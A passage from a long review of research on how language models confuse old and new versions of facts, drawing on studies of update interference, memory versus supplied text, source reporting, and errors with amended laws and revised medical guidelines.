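Guo and colleagues also found that models still encoded the current value when they gave an old one. In these cases, a linear probe of the last layer assigned the current value an average probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 3% to 6% with shuffled labels. Qwen's attention favored old values more strongly when its answer was wrong, but Llama's showed no clear difference.

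### First values and latest values

The February customer needs an older version, so models also need to find early values. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models the same streams and asked for either the first or the latest value of a key. With 3 values per key, models averaged 94% on both. With 300, they averaged 25% for first values and 3% for latest values.

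Every model recalled first values better than latest values. Chattaraj and Raj call this the reverse of the usual human pattern, though in people the balance between earlier and later material shifts with time and with the number of earlier lists. The layout may have made first values easier to find, because each stream opened with all 46 of them in one block, while the latest values were scattered among other updates.

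To summarize each model's results, the study plots accuracy against log₁₀(N + 1), where N is the number of values per key, and measures the area under the curve from N = 3 to N = 300. A model that is always right scores 100 × (log₁₀ 301 − log₁₀ 4), or about 188. The models differed enormously:

| Model | Score for first values | Score for latest values |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
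| Claude Opus 4.5 | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 126.1 | 1.0 |

The o1 score of 22.0 is what a model would get if it were always right with 3 values and always wrong with 10 or more, and o4-mini has exactly the same score. It would be strange if o1 could find the first of 300 values every time but never the latest of ten. Missing answers may partly explain the score, because 42.5% of all latest-value errors contained no value. The contrast between o1 and Claude Opus 4.5 is therefore weak evidence that reasoning models are especially prone to outdated-version errors.

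Another 56% of the latest-value errors were earlier values of the same key. Inventions made up only 0.2% of latest-value errors and 0.9% of first-value errors, which conflicts with Wang and Sun's finding that invented words became common at high counts. The two studies tested different models and classified errors differently, but in both, earlier values were a major source of error. More than 97% of the wrong answers in the later study gave no sign of uncertainty.

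### Whether larger models do better

Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted interference better. Across 30 open models, size class and context length together explained 26% of the variation in scores, and only size had a significant effect. Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained 49% of the variation for first values but only 6% for latest values, and the 6% could easily be chance. As a possible explanation, they suggest that their sample contained more mixture-of-experts models, whose total parameter count overstates their capacity because they use only some of their parameters for each word.

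A more basic problem is that the second study had to estimate the size of closed models. It lists GPT-4.1 and the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano at 1,760 billion parameters each, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano at 2,500 billion each. GPT-5 scored 99.2 for latest values and GPT-5-nano scored 21.0, but with these estimates, size can't explain the difference. Wang and Sun's result for open models is more trustworthy, although size still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

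The studies' findings also differ on which old value a model is likely to give. Chattaraj and Raj found that with few updates, wrong answers came mostly from the start of the stream. Guo and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-7B returned one of four old values, it was the most recent one 81% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. If a prompt contained five versions of a refund policy, these findings would predict different mistakes, so a shop would have to test its own model and prompt.

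### Newer models and harder histories

Simple overwriting has become much easier for recent reasoning models. Guo and colleagues updated an identifier, such as a meeting room, until the prompt contained 256 old values. They then asked for the current one in 36 scenarios:

| Model | Current value | Old value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 0 |

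GPT-4o wrote at most one sentence of reasoning, while the other three could reason at length. GPT-5 did far better here than in Chattaraj and Raj's streams, perhaps because it had to follow one identifier instead of 46 keys.

Newer models also did well with rules that resemble real policies. In one set of tasks, a model had to book venues or schedule sessions while 24 or 96 directives changed the requirements. Some directives set shared defaults, some overrode those defaults for one project, and some canceled specific earlier directives. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 made the best decision in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The remaining answers were incomplete or unusable, and none was a readable decision based on an outdated requirement.

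Strong models still made many errors when the histories were much longer. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels or software files between 16 slots, and asked what one slot contained at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and nine of its other answers were cut off at the output limit. Both models got all 40 right when the prompt listed the final contents instead.

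The paper treats these as further cases of models using old values, but they look more like slips in a long calculation. In one example, Opus traced 210 moves correctly and then misread the next one. Wrong answers were often items that had been in the slot before, but after so many moves among only 16 items, nearly every item would have been there at some point. The tests are still a useful comparison for laws, where a reader may have to apply a chain of amendments to an old text, and they suggest giving the model the consolidated text instead.

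Delayed changes may make the task harder. In a smaller test with 1,024-line logs, some operations took effect only when a later line confirmed them, much as an amendment may wait for a commencement order. Opus 4.8 got 12 of 17 questions right, compared with 16 of 17 when each change took effect on the line that stated it, though the difference could be due to chance.

### False recognition of recombined facts

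Studies of the fan effect are relevant to blended answers because they test whether models detect false combinations of familiar details. The earliest study on language models, *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* (Roberts, Moore and colleagues, 2024), put 26 facts in a prompt, such as "The Nurse is in the Studio", and measured the probabilities that models assigned to "present" and "absent" for various pairs of a person and a place. When a pair was absent, Mistral and a related model, SOLAR, were less confident in saying so if the person appeared in more facts. Pairs that were present showed no reliable effect. Roberts and colleagues say it is unclear whether these changes in probability cause actual mistakes.

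Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, did find mistakes. They gave GPT-4.1 a list of invented objects and locations, with each object paired with 1 to 20 locations and each location with the same number of objects. They then asked about listed pairs and new combinations of the same objects and locations. It recognized 97% of the listed pairs when each item had one partner and 99% when each had twenty, but it also wrongly accepted 17% of the new combinations with one partner and 53% with twenty.

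ACT-R's explanation of the fan effect predicts weaker evidence for true facts as the number of associations grows. But in GPT-4.1, evidence for true facts stayed strong while false combinations became more convincing. Cao and colleagues suggest that familiar parts make the whole seem familiar, as global matching models of human memory predict. False recognition also rose in people, from 9% with one association to 22% with four, in a 1983 experiment by Reder and Ross.

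If a shop used a second model to check its chatbot's answers, this could lead the checker to accept "You have 30 days from delivery". But false recognition was about the same with one partner as with two, and started to rise only at three. GPT-4.1 also had to search 980 pairs in one prompt. The checker would be safer if it quoted the sentence that supports the answer, because no such sentence exists for a blended answer.

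### Proposed fixes

Telling a model to ignore old values helps little. Wang and Sun inserted instructions such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art" near the end of the stream. At 100 values per key, this improved accuracy by less than 10 points, and wrong answers clustered around the values just before the instruction. Asking models to reason step by step didn't help. In three of four pairs of models, the reasoning version did no better than the ordinary one. The recent results for GPT-5 and Gemini show that this no longer holds for the strongest models.

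Wang and Sun had more success when they inserted a fake exchange in which the user asked for all the current values and the assistant answered, followed by a new request with the remaining updates. With 150 values per key, Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well as it normally did with 30 to 45. The fake exchange makes the earlier stream look like a finished task. This helps if only the latest value matters, but it could make version 3 harder to use for the February customer.

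Labeling an old value as old helps more when there are few updates. Guo and colleagues tested conversations where a user changed a preference and later mentioned the old choice again, adding a statement that the old choice "was an earlier choice" and was "no longer current". With one old value, GPT-4o's correct answers rose from 97 to 117 out of 120 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 27 to 96. Part of this gain came from removing an ambiguity, because the original wording could sound as if the user had switched back. Moving a clearly labeled old value closer to the question increased how often Qwen gave old values from 15% to 37% of cases, while GPT-4o never gave them in either arrangement.

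Guo and colleagues also changed the models' attention directly. A program identified the current and old values in the prompt, then raised the attention scores of the former and lowered those of the latter. They compared this with simply adding a reminder of the current value before the question:

| Model | No help | Changed attention | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16% | 95% | 99% |
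| Mistral-7B | 5% | 81% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 89% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47% | 92% | 83% |

The method requires access to the model's internals and a program that can already identify the current value. Anyone with such a program could often use its output directly.

In *Learning to Forget*, Xie (2026) proposes that a model learn which values to suppress, much as sleep may clear out memories. The system, SleepGate, compares the stored entries for a prompt and marks an entry as replaced if a later one concerns the same thing. A small network then scores each entry, and low-scoring entries receive less attention. SleepGate found the latest value 99.5% of the time with 5 values, 97% with 10, 73.5% with 15 and 16.5% with 30. Five alternatives never exceeded 18%.

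That comparison is much weaker than it looks, because Xie tested only a tiny model, with 793,000 parameters, on artificial sequences. Without SleepGate, the model got only 8% right even with a single value and nothing to confuse it with, so it had barely learned the task.

Compressing a model can make interference worse. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026), in *Compress and Forget*, stored the weights of three small open models with 4 bits per number instead of 16, a common way to save memory. With 64 values for one item, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 81% to 68%. Its average over all the tests fell only from 97.6% to 96.5%, so a developer who looked only at the average could miss the problem. Accuracy fell for words such as moods and occupations but not for numbers, so compression may not affect an update such as a change from 30 days to 14.

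### From word lists to policy versions

A refund policy may have only four versions, so the averages at 300 values overstate the risk for most policies. The summary scores do too, because only 23% of Chattaraj and Raj's scale covers the range from 3 to 10 values. Strong models make few errors in that range, but small ones can still fail. Phi-3.5-mini, one of the models in the compression study, got only 62% right with 8 values even before compression.

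Real policies are also easier than the streams in some ways, because they have headings and dates, and each version is usually a complete document instead of being scattered among other updates. But they are harder in that their versions share wording and a changed detail can be far from its heading. The length of each version may also make them harder. In Wang and Sun's streams, increasing each value from one word to ten reduced every model's accuracy to below 40%, but those values were words run together without spaces, which are much harder to copy than a sentence.

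The streams differ most from a shop's prompt in how a model can tell which version applies. In the streams, the latest value for a key always comes last, and the question is explicitly about either the first or the latest value. A shop's prompt might contain version 4 before version 3, and the customer might give only a purchase date. The model would have to read the dates, work out which version covers the purchase and take the number from that version. None of these experiments tests all three steps on long documents, or includes questions about a version in the middle of the history. A shop could test this by putting its own policy versions in different orders and asking about purchases from each period.

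## Whether models can tell memory from supplied text

A chatbot that learned version 3 of a refund policy in training and has version 4 in its prompt may answer from either. If a customer asks where the answer came from, the chatbot will name a source, but it may not have used that source.

### Which source wins

*Memory vs. Context?* tested 31 open models with false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", each followed by a question about the same fact. Across six kinds of fact, the models gave the answer from memory 24% of the time on average, and the rate ranged from 7% for company founders to 58% for official languages. Some of the rates were low because models didn't know the facts. For example, Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't say who wrote the books even without a false statement.

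Several factors changed the balance:

| Factor | Effect |
|---|---|
| Size | Larger models gave the remembered answer more often (rank correlation 0.53) |
| How often people write about the country | Clear effect in 17 of 31 models, none in Qwen3-32B, the largest |
| Training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant | Remembered answers fell by 13 points in Qwen3 and rose by 21 in Ministral-3 Instruct |
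| Stating the false claim twice | Every Pythia model then followed it at least 85% of the time |
| A fluent passage built around the false claim | All 31 models followed it more often, by a median of 19 points |
| Wording of the question | Changed the rate of remembered answers by up to 95 points |

The wording of the prompt had a large effect. Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital in the question-and-answer format, but did so 95% of the time when continuing a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of". A single figure for how strongly a model relies on memory therefore means little without the exact prompt. The conditions were also artificial, because the models got raw text instead of a chat and could write only ten tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

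*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested newer models in ordinary chats. When a false statement came with the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed it 98% to 99% of the time. In another test, each model first answered from memory and saw the false statement only in the next turn. Claude and GPT-5.5 then switched to the false answer about 85% of the time, Gemini 96% and DeepSeek V3 only 53%. Claude switched on 95% of questions about obscure subjects but only 72% of those about well-known ones.

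A model is often right to resist a false statement, but in the shop's case the new document is correct. A chatbot that has already told a customer "30 days" may be less likely to accept version 4 if the search program fetches it a turn later, so the shop should supply the policy before the chatbot's first answer.

Clear instructions also help. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, all five followed it every time. When told to rely on their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6% of the time and Claude 8%, but DeepSeek still followed it 71% of the time.

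Facts that change may be a harder case. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), supplied text persuaded models least when facts change over time or are disputed. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed mattered more than how well known it was. Jeripity Venkata found that the number of edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database, had no such effect, but most of the test questions were about stable facts, such as who directed a film.

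Details that conflict with memory may also make a document harder to use. *MemoReason* (2026) compared factual documents with altered copies. On questions whose answer differed between the two, all nine models did worse with the altered copy, six of them significantly. The drop alone doesn't show that the models gave the remembered answer instead.

Customers can supply misleading text too, such as an old copy of the policy. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, gave 27 models multiple-choice questions along with statements attributed to a user or a document. In 39 of 54 comparisons, statements attributed to a document had more influence than those attributed to a user. But most models were bad at telling helpful statements from harmful ones. Models whose own answer was wrong adopted a correct statement 78%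 to 90% of the time on average, but models whose own answer was right kept it only 31% to 41% of the time when the statement was wrong.

### Asking a model for its source

The simplest way to find out which source a model used is to ask it. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied how models produce this reply, which they call a source report. They considered three possible mechanisms:

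- **Rereading:** the model looks at the document again and checks whether it contains the answer.
- **Judging:** the model compares the answer with its own knowledge. An answer it knows to be false, for example, must have come from the document.
- **A saved state:** while answering, the model stores information related to the source and uses it later for the report.

A model can store such information in its key-value cache, which holds numbers for every token processed so far. The model uses these numbers, through attention, when it processes later tokens. Each token's numbers depend on the text before it, so the question "What is the capital of France?" produces different numbers after a sentence about France than after one about snow.

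Afendulev and colleagues gave four open models (7 to 32 billion parameters) one-sentence documents, each followed by a question. Given "The capital of France is Tokyo", the models answered "Tokyo" and reported the document as their source. When the sentence was about snow instead, they answered "Paris" and reported their own knowledge as the source.

To test whether models reread the document when reporting an answer's source, the researchers waited until a model had answered, then deleted the document's part of the cache or replaced it with another document's. None of the reports changed, although the models could quote the replacement. Even with the sentence about Tokyo gone, a model that had answered "Tokyo" still named the document as its source.

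The researchers tested judging with pairs of runs that had the same question and the same answer, "Paris", but a document that supported the answer in one run and was irrelevant in the other. When they copied the cached numbers for the question and answer from one run into the other, every report changed to match the run they came from. The model's knowledge, its answer and the document in the second run stayed the same, so neither judging nor rereading can explain the change. The report must depend on a state saved during answering. With longer Wikipedia paragraphs, 97% to 100% of reports changed in the same way.

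In the two smaller models, the researchers also found directions in the cached numbers that controlled the report. Shifting the numbers along these directions reversed at least 98.9% of reports, compared with at most 1.1% for random shifts of the same size. Applying the shift while the model was still answering changed the answer in 51% to 85% of cases, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", even though the instructions favored the other source. The cached numbers are therefore connected to the choice of source as well as to the later report.

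These results don't show how often source reports are true. Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs where both the original answer and the report were the expected ones, and they used a single wording of the source question. Their choice of expected report is also debatable. If the document contained "Paris" and the model could have answered without it, the expected report was "document", but the model may have recalled the answer anyway. The saved state could record that the document contained the answer, not that the model used it, and Afendulev and colleagues leave this open. A chatbot that recalls "14 days" with version 4 in its prompt might still name the document as its source.

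### When both sources agree

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) explains why the answer can't show which source the chatbot used either. If 14 days is both in the document and in what the chatbot learned in training, it writes "14 days" whichever it used. This does no harm until the shop introduces a version 5 with a different period. A chatbot that had been reading its prompt will then probably give the new number, while one that had been recalling the rule may keep answering 14.

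A citation doesn't prove that a model took a statement from the cited document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes a test of one model, Command R+, using statements it had already cited. The researchers added these statements to other documents, some chosen at random, and checked whether the model would now cite those documents. The results made them suspect that models commonly answer first and then look for a supporting document.

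Changing the supplied text is a better test of whether a model used it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes replacing a value throughout the retrieved passages, including their titles, and asking the question again. If the model gives the new value, it used the passages, and if it gives the old one, it relied on memory. Every copy has to change because, as *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) shows, a model can still answer correctly when researchers hide one copy of a fact but leave another elsewhere in the input.

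Yu and colleagues looked for a signal inside the model instead. Their detector works in three steps:

1. It runs the model with and without the document and records the internal numbers at the last token in several layers.
2. For each layer, it measures how far the document moved these numbers along one chosen direction.
3. A classifier uses the distances to predict whether the document was in the model's training data. It also uses features of the model's output, but these added almost nothing.

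On Wikipedia passages, the detector's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models (0.5 is chance). Methods that used only the text's probability scored 0.55 to 0.60.

But the detector predicts whether a document was in training, not whether the model recalled it while answering. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that these differ, because a model can still read a document it has seen before. The training passages all dated from before March 2017 and the others from after February 2018, so the detector may partly respond to the age of the text. A check with passages on similar topics didn't remove the difference in dates. On another collection of Wikipedia text, the detector did no better than chance, which Yu and colleagues attribute to differences in where the two groups of documents came from.

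### A human memory test for models

In psychology, reality monitoring means telling what one perceived from what one imagined. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a human test of this for six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. Each model either copied a pair of words or was given one word and made up a second to go with it. It then had to label the second word as supplied or made up.

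When asked immediately, the models recognized their own words 100% of the time, which was easy because the words were still in the same exchange. Their accuracy for words they had been given varied much more and fell to 48% in one case.

In a second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before the source questions began. The pattern reversed, with 66% accuracy for given words and 48% for their own. In half of the conversations the models also got feedback on whether they were right, which changed the result considerably:

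| | Given words called "given" | Own words called "given" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76% | 62% | 15 points |
| Feedback | 57% | 43% | 13 points |

The same subtraction separated memory from guessing for the clerk who usually said "current". Without feedback, the models said "given" most of the time whether or not it was true, so their 76% accuracy on given words mostly reflects a habit of choosing that answer. One version of Gemma 3 27B called all its own words "given" in 376 of 400 conversations. Feedback raised accuracy on the models' own words from 38% to 57%, but the small difference in the last column didn't grow. On average, feedback made the models guess more evenly but didn't make them better at telling the sources apart.

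Models varied widely around these averages. Without feedback, most were close to chance, but Llama 3.3 70B distinguished the sources well. With feedback, Gemma 3 12B was wrong more often than right. The models rated their confidence almost exactly the same for right and wrong answers.

Some apparent source errors were reading errors. In one set-up, Gemma 3 12B failed to copy the given word 63% of the time. If a model writes its own word instead and then labels that word as its own, it has misread the prompt but identified the source correctly. In the immediate test, most models identified given words almost perfectly when they had copied them correctly. After the delay, accuracy was no longer close to 100% even for correctly copied words, so many of those errors were source errors.

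A tester could make the same mistake with the refund policy. If the chatbot misreads version 4 and answers "30 days", the answer looks as if it came from version 3. Asking the chatbot to quote the sentence it relied on would help separate the two errors.

The comparison with human memory is also loose, because a person in such an experiment can't look back at the list, while a model normally has the whole conversation in its context. The test therefore measures how well a model can work out who wrote a word earlier in the conversation, and we can learn little from it about facts stored in the weights. Ranjan and colleagues also left the context length at their software's default. If any conversation exceeded that limit, the earliest pairs may have been missing.

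### From two sources to two versions

Telling memory from a document is a coarser task than telling version 3 from version 4. If both policies are in the prompt, "the document" is the correct source for both 30 days and 14 days, so that answer doesn't help the customer. The same is true of "my own knowledge" if both policies are in the weights. The sources in these experiments also differed far more than two versions of a policy do, and people confuse similar sources more often. A model could pass all of these tests and still name the wrong version.

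*ATTRICITE* (2026), which trained a small model to find the paper that a passage cites, gives an example of such an error. The passage was about FlashAttention, a method for reducing attention's memory use, and the correct citation was the paper on its second version, FlashAttention-2. Citing the original paper would be wrong, even though it is about the right method.

A shop could adapt the test that replaces values in a document by giving each policy its own invented number. In a test copy, version 3 might allow 33 days and version 4 might allow 17. The chatbot's answer to the March customer would then show where the number probably came from:

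| Answer | Likely source |
|---|---|
| 17 days | Version 4 in the prompt |
| 33 days | Version 3 in the prompt |
| 14 days | Version 4 in the weights |
| 30 days | Version 3 in the weights, or a guess based on other shops |

The tester could also ask which version the chatbot used and check whether that version matches the number it gave. A chatbot that answers "33 days" and names version 4 has confused the versions, even though it correctly reports that it used a document.

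## Tests on changing laws and medical guidelines

Researchers have also tested models on real laws and medical guidelines that changed. Law is a demanding test of whether a model can choose the right version, because the latest version is often the wrong one. Under the principle of non-retroactivity, a case normally falls under the law in force when the relevant events happened, even if a court decides it after the law has changed. Exceptions include cases where the newer law fills a gap in the old one or protects people's rights better.

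### Questions about German law

In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) used a language model to write questions about amendments to six German statutes. Three legal reviewers accepted 312 of the 697 drafts.

In one of the cases, an auditor negligently approves false accounts in March 2020, and the company later loses 1.2 million euros. The company can recover only 1 million from the auditor, because that was the cap on an auditor's liability for such a company in March 2020. The cap in today's commercial code is 1.5 million, which would cover the full loss, so a model that awards 1.2 million has made a later-version error.

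In 197 of the questions, including this one, the answer depends on an older version of the law. The other 115 concern amendments that took effect after November 2024. In one of these, a tenant emails an objection to the end of a lease in February 2025, and email objections have been valid only since that January. Two models with training cutoffs before the amendments answered these 115 questions, and three newer models answered the questions about older law.

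Each model answered from its weights alone, with web search, and with two search systems that supplied only provisions valid on the date in the question. The table shows how often the legal conclusion was fully correct, with a range where the two filtered systems differed:

| Model | Question depends on | No documents | Web search | Provisions filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Law changed after training | 40% | 47% | 83% |
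| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Law changed after training | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | One older provision | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One older provision | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | One older provision | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Several provisions, at least one older | 43% | 39% | 57–62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Several provisions, at least one older | 26% | 64% | 74–79% |
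| DeepSeek V3.2 | Several provisions, at least one older | 27% | 30% | 39–45% |

The scores without documents are hard to interpret. Many questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model can apply the wrong rule and still reach the right conclusion. ChatGPT-5.1 got 40% of the conclusions right, but it applied the correct version in only 14% of its answers, and its legal reasoning was never fully correct. Refusals also lower the scores. The prompt told models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to decline if the information was insufficient, but in this setting they had no texts. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 questions about a single older provision.

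The errors on recent amendments are outdated-version errors, but they probably come from ignorance, since the models finished training before the law changed. The questions about older law test version confusion better, because a model could have learned both versions.

With web search, models scored 20 to 24 points higher on cases dated after October 2014 than on earlier ones. Prior and colleagues see this as a bias toward newer law, because search engines favor recent pages and so tend to return the current statute. But all the questions in this comparison depended on older law, and the gap doesn't show that models applied the current version to the earliest cases. The gap may instead exist because old texts are harder to find online. The other settings showed no significant gap, and Prior and colleagues call their overall evidence for a recency bias mixed.

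### Three ways to apply the wrong law

A model that awards the company 1.2 million euros may have failed in one of three ways. It may lack the fact that the cap rose, or the date of the change. It may have the dates but base the cap on the wrong event, such as the later loss instead of the faulty audit. Or it may have the dates and the rule about which event counts, but apply the current cap without connecting them.

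Evidence for the third failure comes from China, where a new Civil Code replaced several older laws on 1 January 2021. A court that hears a dispute in 2023 about a guarantee given in 2016 may still have to apply the older law. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 civil judgments issued between 2022 and 2024, half citing the older laws and half citing the Code. They gave models the facts and the plaintiff's claims from samples of these cases and asked which provisions applied.

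The score is the number of provisions that the model named in the right version, divided by the number of provisions that either the model or the court named. If the court cited two provisions and the model named one of them in the right version plus an irrelevant one, the model would score 1 out of 3.

Nine models scored between 70% and 84% on cases under the new Code, but only between 1% and 24% on cases under the older laws. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from citing the Code where an older law governed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82% on new-law cases and 1% on old-law cases, which is close to what we would expect from a model that can't tell versions apart and always applies the current law. GPT-5.4 scored lowest on new-law cases and highest on old-law cases, so it would have ranked last on a test limited to current law.

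The models did much better on direct questions about the law. Huang and colleagues showed them the text of a provision and asked whether it came from the Code or the earlier statute. The models got 88% to 100% of these 50 questions right. They also got more than 80% right on 16 questions about which law applies in a given situation. For example, if people signed a contract before the Code took effect but carried it out afterwards, the Code governs disputes about how they carried it out.

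Missing knowledge therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the failures. But the direct questions offered only two options and, unlike the case questions, made it obvious that the choice was between old and new law.

A short reminder to consider when events happened and whether the law applies retroactively gave the models part of that cue. On old-law cases, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 13% to 50% at medium reasoning effort and GPT-5.4's from 24% to 42% at high effort, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from 1% to 11% at its maximum effort. The reminder also made four open models' predictions less certain at points where the reasoning concerned versions. Huang and colleagues suggest that, without the reminder, the models had settled on the newer law too quickly.

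However, they tested the reminder only on old-law cases. It may have led models to cite older laws more often in general, without making them better at telling old-law cases from new-law ones. That would raise these scores but lower the scores on new-law cases.

Scores for newer models, which answered without the reminder, show a trade-off of this kind:

| Model and reasoning effort | Old-law cases | New-law cases |
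|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, none | 12% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 41% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | 3% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 36% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low | 4% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, extra high | 27% | 70% |

In the formulas for the clerk, a change in guessing habit alone raises one score by as much as it lowers the other. Here the gains on old-law cases are larger than the losses on new-law cases, so reasoning seems to have helped these models distinguish the cases as well as changing their preference. The comparison is rough because the scores also depend on finding the relevant provisions. More reasoning didn't always help. GPT-5.6 Sol fell back to 33% on old-law cases at maximum effort, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell to 13%.

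Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LexKairos*, tested the separate skills in more detail with eight models, also on Chinese law. When they named a version of a statute and asked when it took effect, the best model got 88% right. When they gave a date and asked which version was in force, the best model got 61% right. In 85% of the errors on the second task, the model named the right statute but the wrong version.

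The direction of these errors is hard to interpret. In this test, later versions of a statute have the year of the amendment or revision added to the original title. A model that leaves out the year therefore names the original version, whether it confused the versions or just gave an incomplete title. Without extended reasoning, 60% of GPT-5.4's version errors were of this kind. Reasoning raised its accuracy on whether a named version was in force on a given date from 67% to 91%, but didn't help it name the version itself.

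These results are compatible with the high scores on Huang and colleagues' direct questions, because recognizing which of two laws a text comes from is easier than recalling the exact name of one amendment among many.

Reading dates in a case was the easiest skill. GPT-5.4 scored 98% at both counting the days between two events and putting four events in order. Applying legal time limits to the facts was harder, with best scores of 77 and 83 out of 100 on two kinds of deadline. But those questions were about whether a right or claim had expired, and didn't require choosing between versions of a law.

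Neither study directly measures the second failure, choosing the wrong event. Putting events in order doesn't require a model to decide which one matters legally, and Huang and colleagues' questions about the rules describe the event only in general terms. In the auditor case, a tester could measure this failure by asking the model which date determines the cap before asking for the amount.

### Errors with the documents supplied

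Giving a model the right documents doesn't always stop it from naming an outdated law. In the Bangladeshi customs test, Sobhani and colleagues asked what the primary legal basis for making customs rules was on 29 May 2024. The correct answer was the Customs Act 2023, which had replaced the Customs Act 1969. Without documents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash named the 1969 act. It gave the same answer when it had documents reflecting the 2023 act, and this time it cited a section of the old act and an audit manual from 2023.

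Sobhani and colleagues conclude that the model failed to choose the right version even though the relevant text was in its prompt. A better search therefore wouldn't have fixed this error. The reference to the manual doesn't show whether the model recalled the old act or found it in an older passage among the supplied documents.

Across the nine models, 34% of answers were right without documents, and supplying the documents corrected another 37%. The remaining 29% were wrong even with them. In 5.5% of cases, the documents turned a right answer into a wrong one. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly recalled that a set of rules took effect on 5 June 2016. When given the document, it answered 2 June instead, apparently because it misread a date in the Bangla calendar.

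Some of the errors models made without the documents look more like guesses than confused memories. Researchers asked nine models to put three baggage allowances for airline crew in date order. The allowance rose from 100 dollars to 300, then fell to 150. All nine answered 100, 150, 300, as if it could only rise. When given the documents, eight of them got the order right.

Each of the 116 questions in a harder set began with a false claim about which instrument had made a change, or when. Even with the correct documents, no model scored above 28%. The score doesn't measure how often models accepted the false claim, because full credit also required every date in the reference answer, and a model could reject the claim but leave out a date. Some models clearly did accept false claims. One agreed that a 2015 notification had changed a product code, although the change came from a different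 order in 2016. It rejected the claim when a search supplied the right order.

Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, compared how models handle misleading texts in law and medicine. The models used reliable medical sources well but had trouble telling useful legal texts from altered ones, and larger models were more prone to this. Some of the legal alterations changed dates, while the medical ones changed details such as symptoms and test results, so the study doesn't show whether models handle successive versions better in medicine than in law. Medical guidelines also change often, though Molfetta and colleagues treat medical knowledge as mostly stable.

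### Guidelines from different years

For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), Guan, Jin and colleagues wrote 721 multiple-choice questions based on differences between older and newer guidelines on the same topic by the same organization. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible recommendations that appear in neither guideline, and "I don't know".

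GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the outdated one 15% of the time and one of the two others 3% of the time. Most of its wrong choices were therefore real recommendations from an older guideline. If it had been guessing at random when it made errors, it would have chosen the two others about twice as often as the outdated one. Smaller models made more errors of both kinds. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, chose the outdated recommendation 25% of the time and one of the two others 14% of the time.

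An outdated answer could still mean that the model had never learned the newer guideline. Accuracy was lower for more recent guidelines, but it declined gradually rather than dropping at the models' training cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training data, which fits the audits that found many old versions in new web data.

They then changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, so that the outdated recommendation became the right answer. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level, depending on the model. In a separate comparison, GPT-5 scored 80% on current guidelines and 38% on older ones, and GPT-4.1 scored 78% and 27%. Choosing at random among the four recommendations would give a score of 25%. Each question named the year of the guideline, but this wasn't enough to make the models reliably choose that year's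 recommendation.

Search tools helped only in some cases. GPT-5's score on older guidelines rose from 38% to 52%, the best result on those guidelines, but one tool lowered its score on current guidelines from 80% to 77%. In one failure, the tool found the right guideline along with other documents, but the model still answered wrongly. Guan and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between the documents.

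Another test checked whether models' answers reflect when a recommendation changed. The researchers asked about both the old and new recommendations on a topic for every year from 2000 to 2026. Ideally, a model's answers would support the old recommendation until the new guideline came out, and the new one afterwards. GPT-5's answers showed this pattern in 3.6% of cases. In 13% they favored the newer recommendation for every year, and in 78% they followed no consistent pattern.

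The 3.6% needs the same caution as the 6% of facts that one model got right for every date, because each case required 54 answers. The percentages also imply that the test covered only 55 cases, of which GPT-5 got two right.

### Applying a revised recommendation

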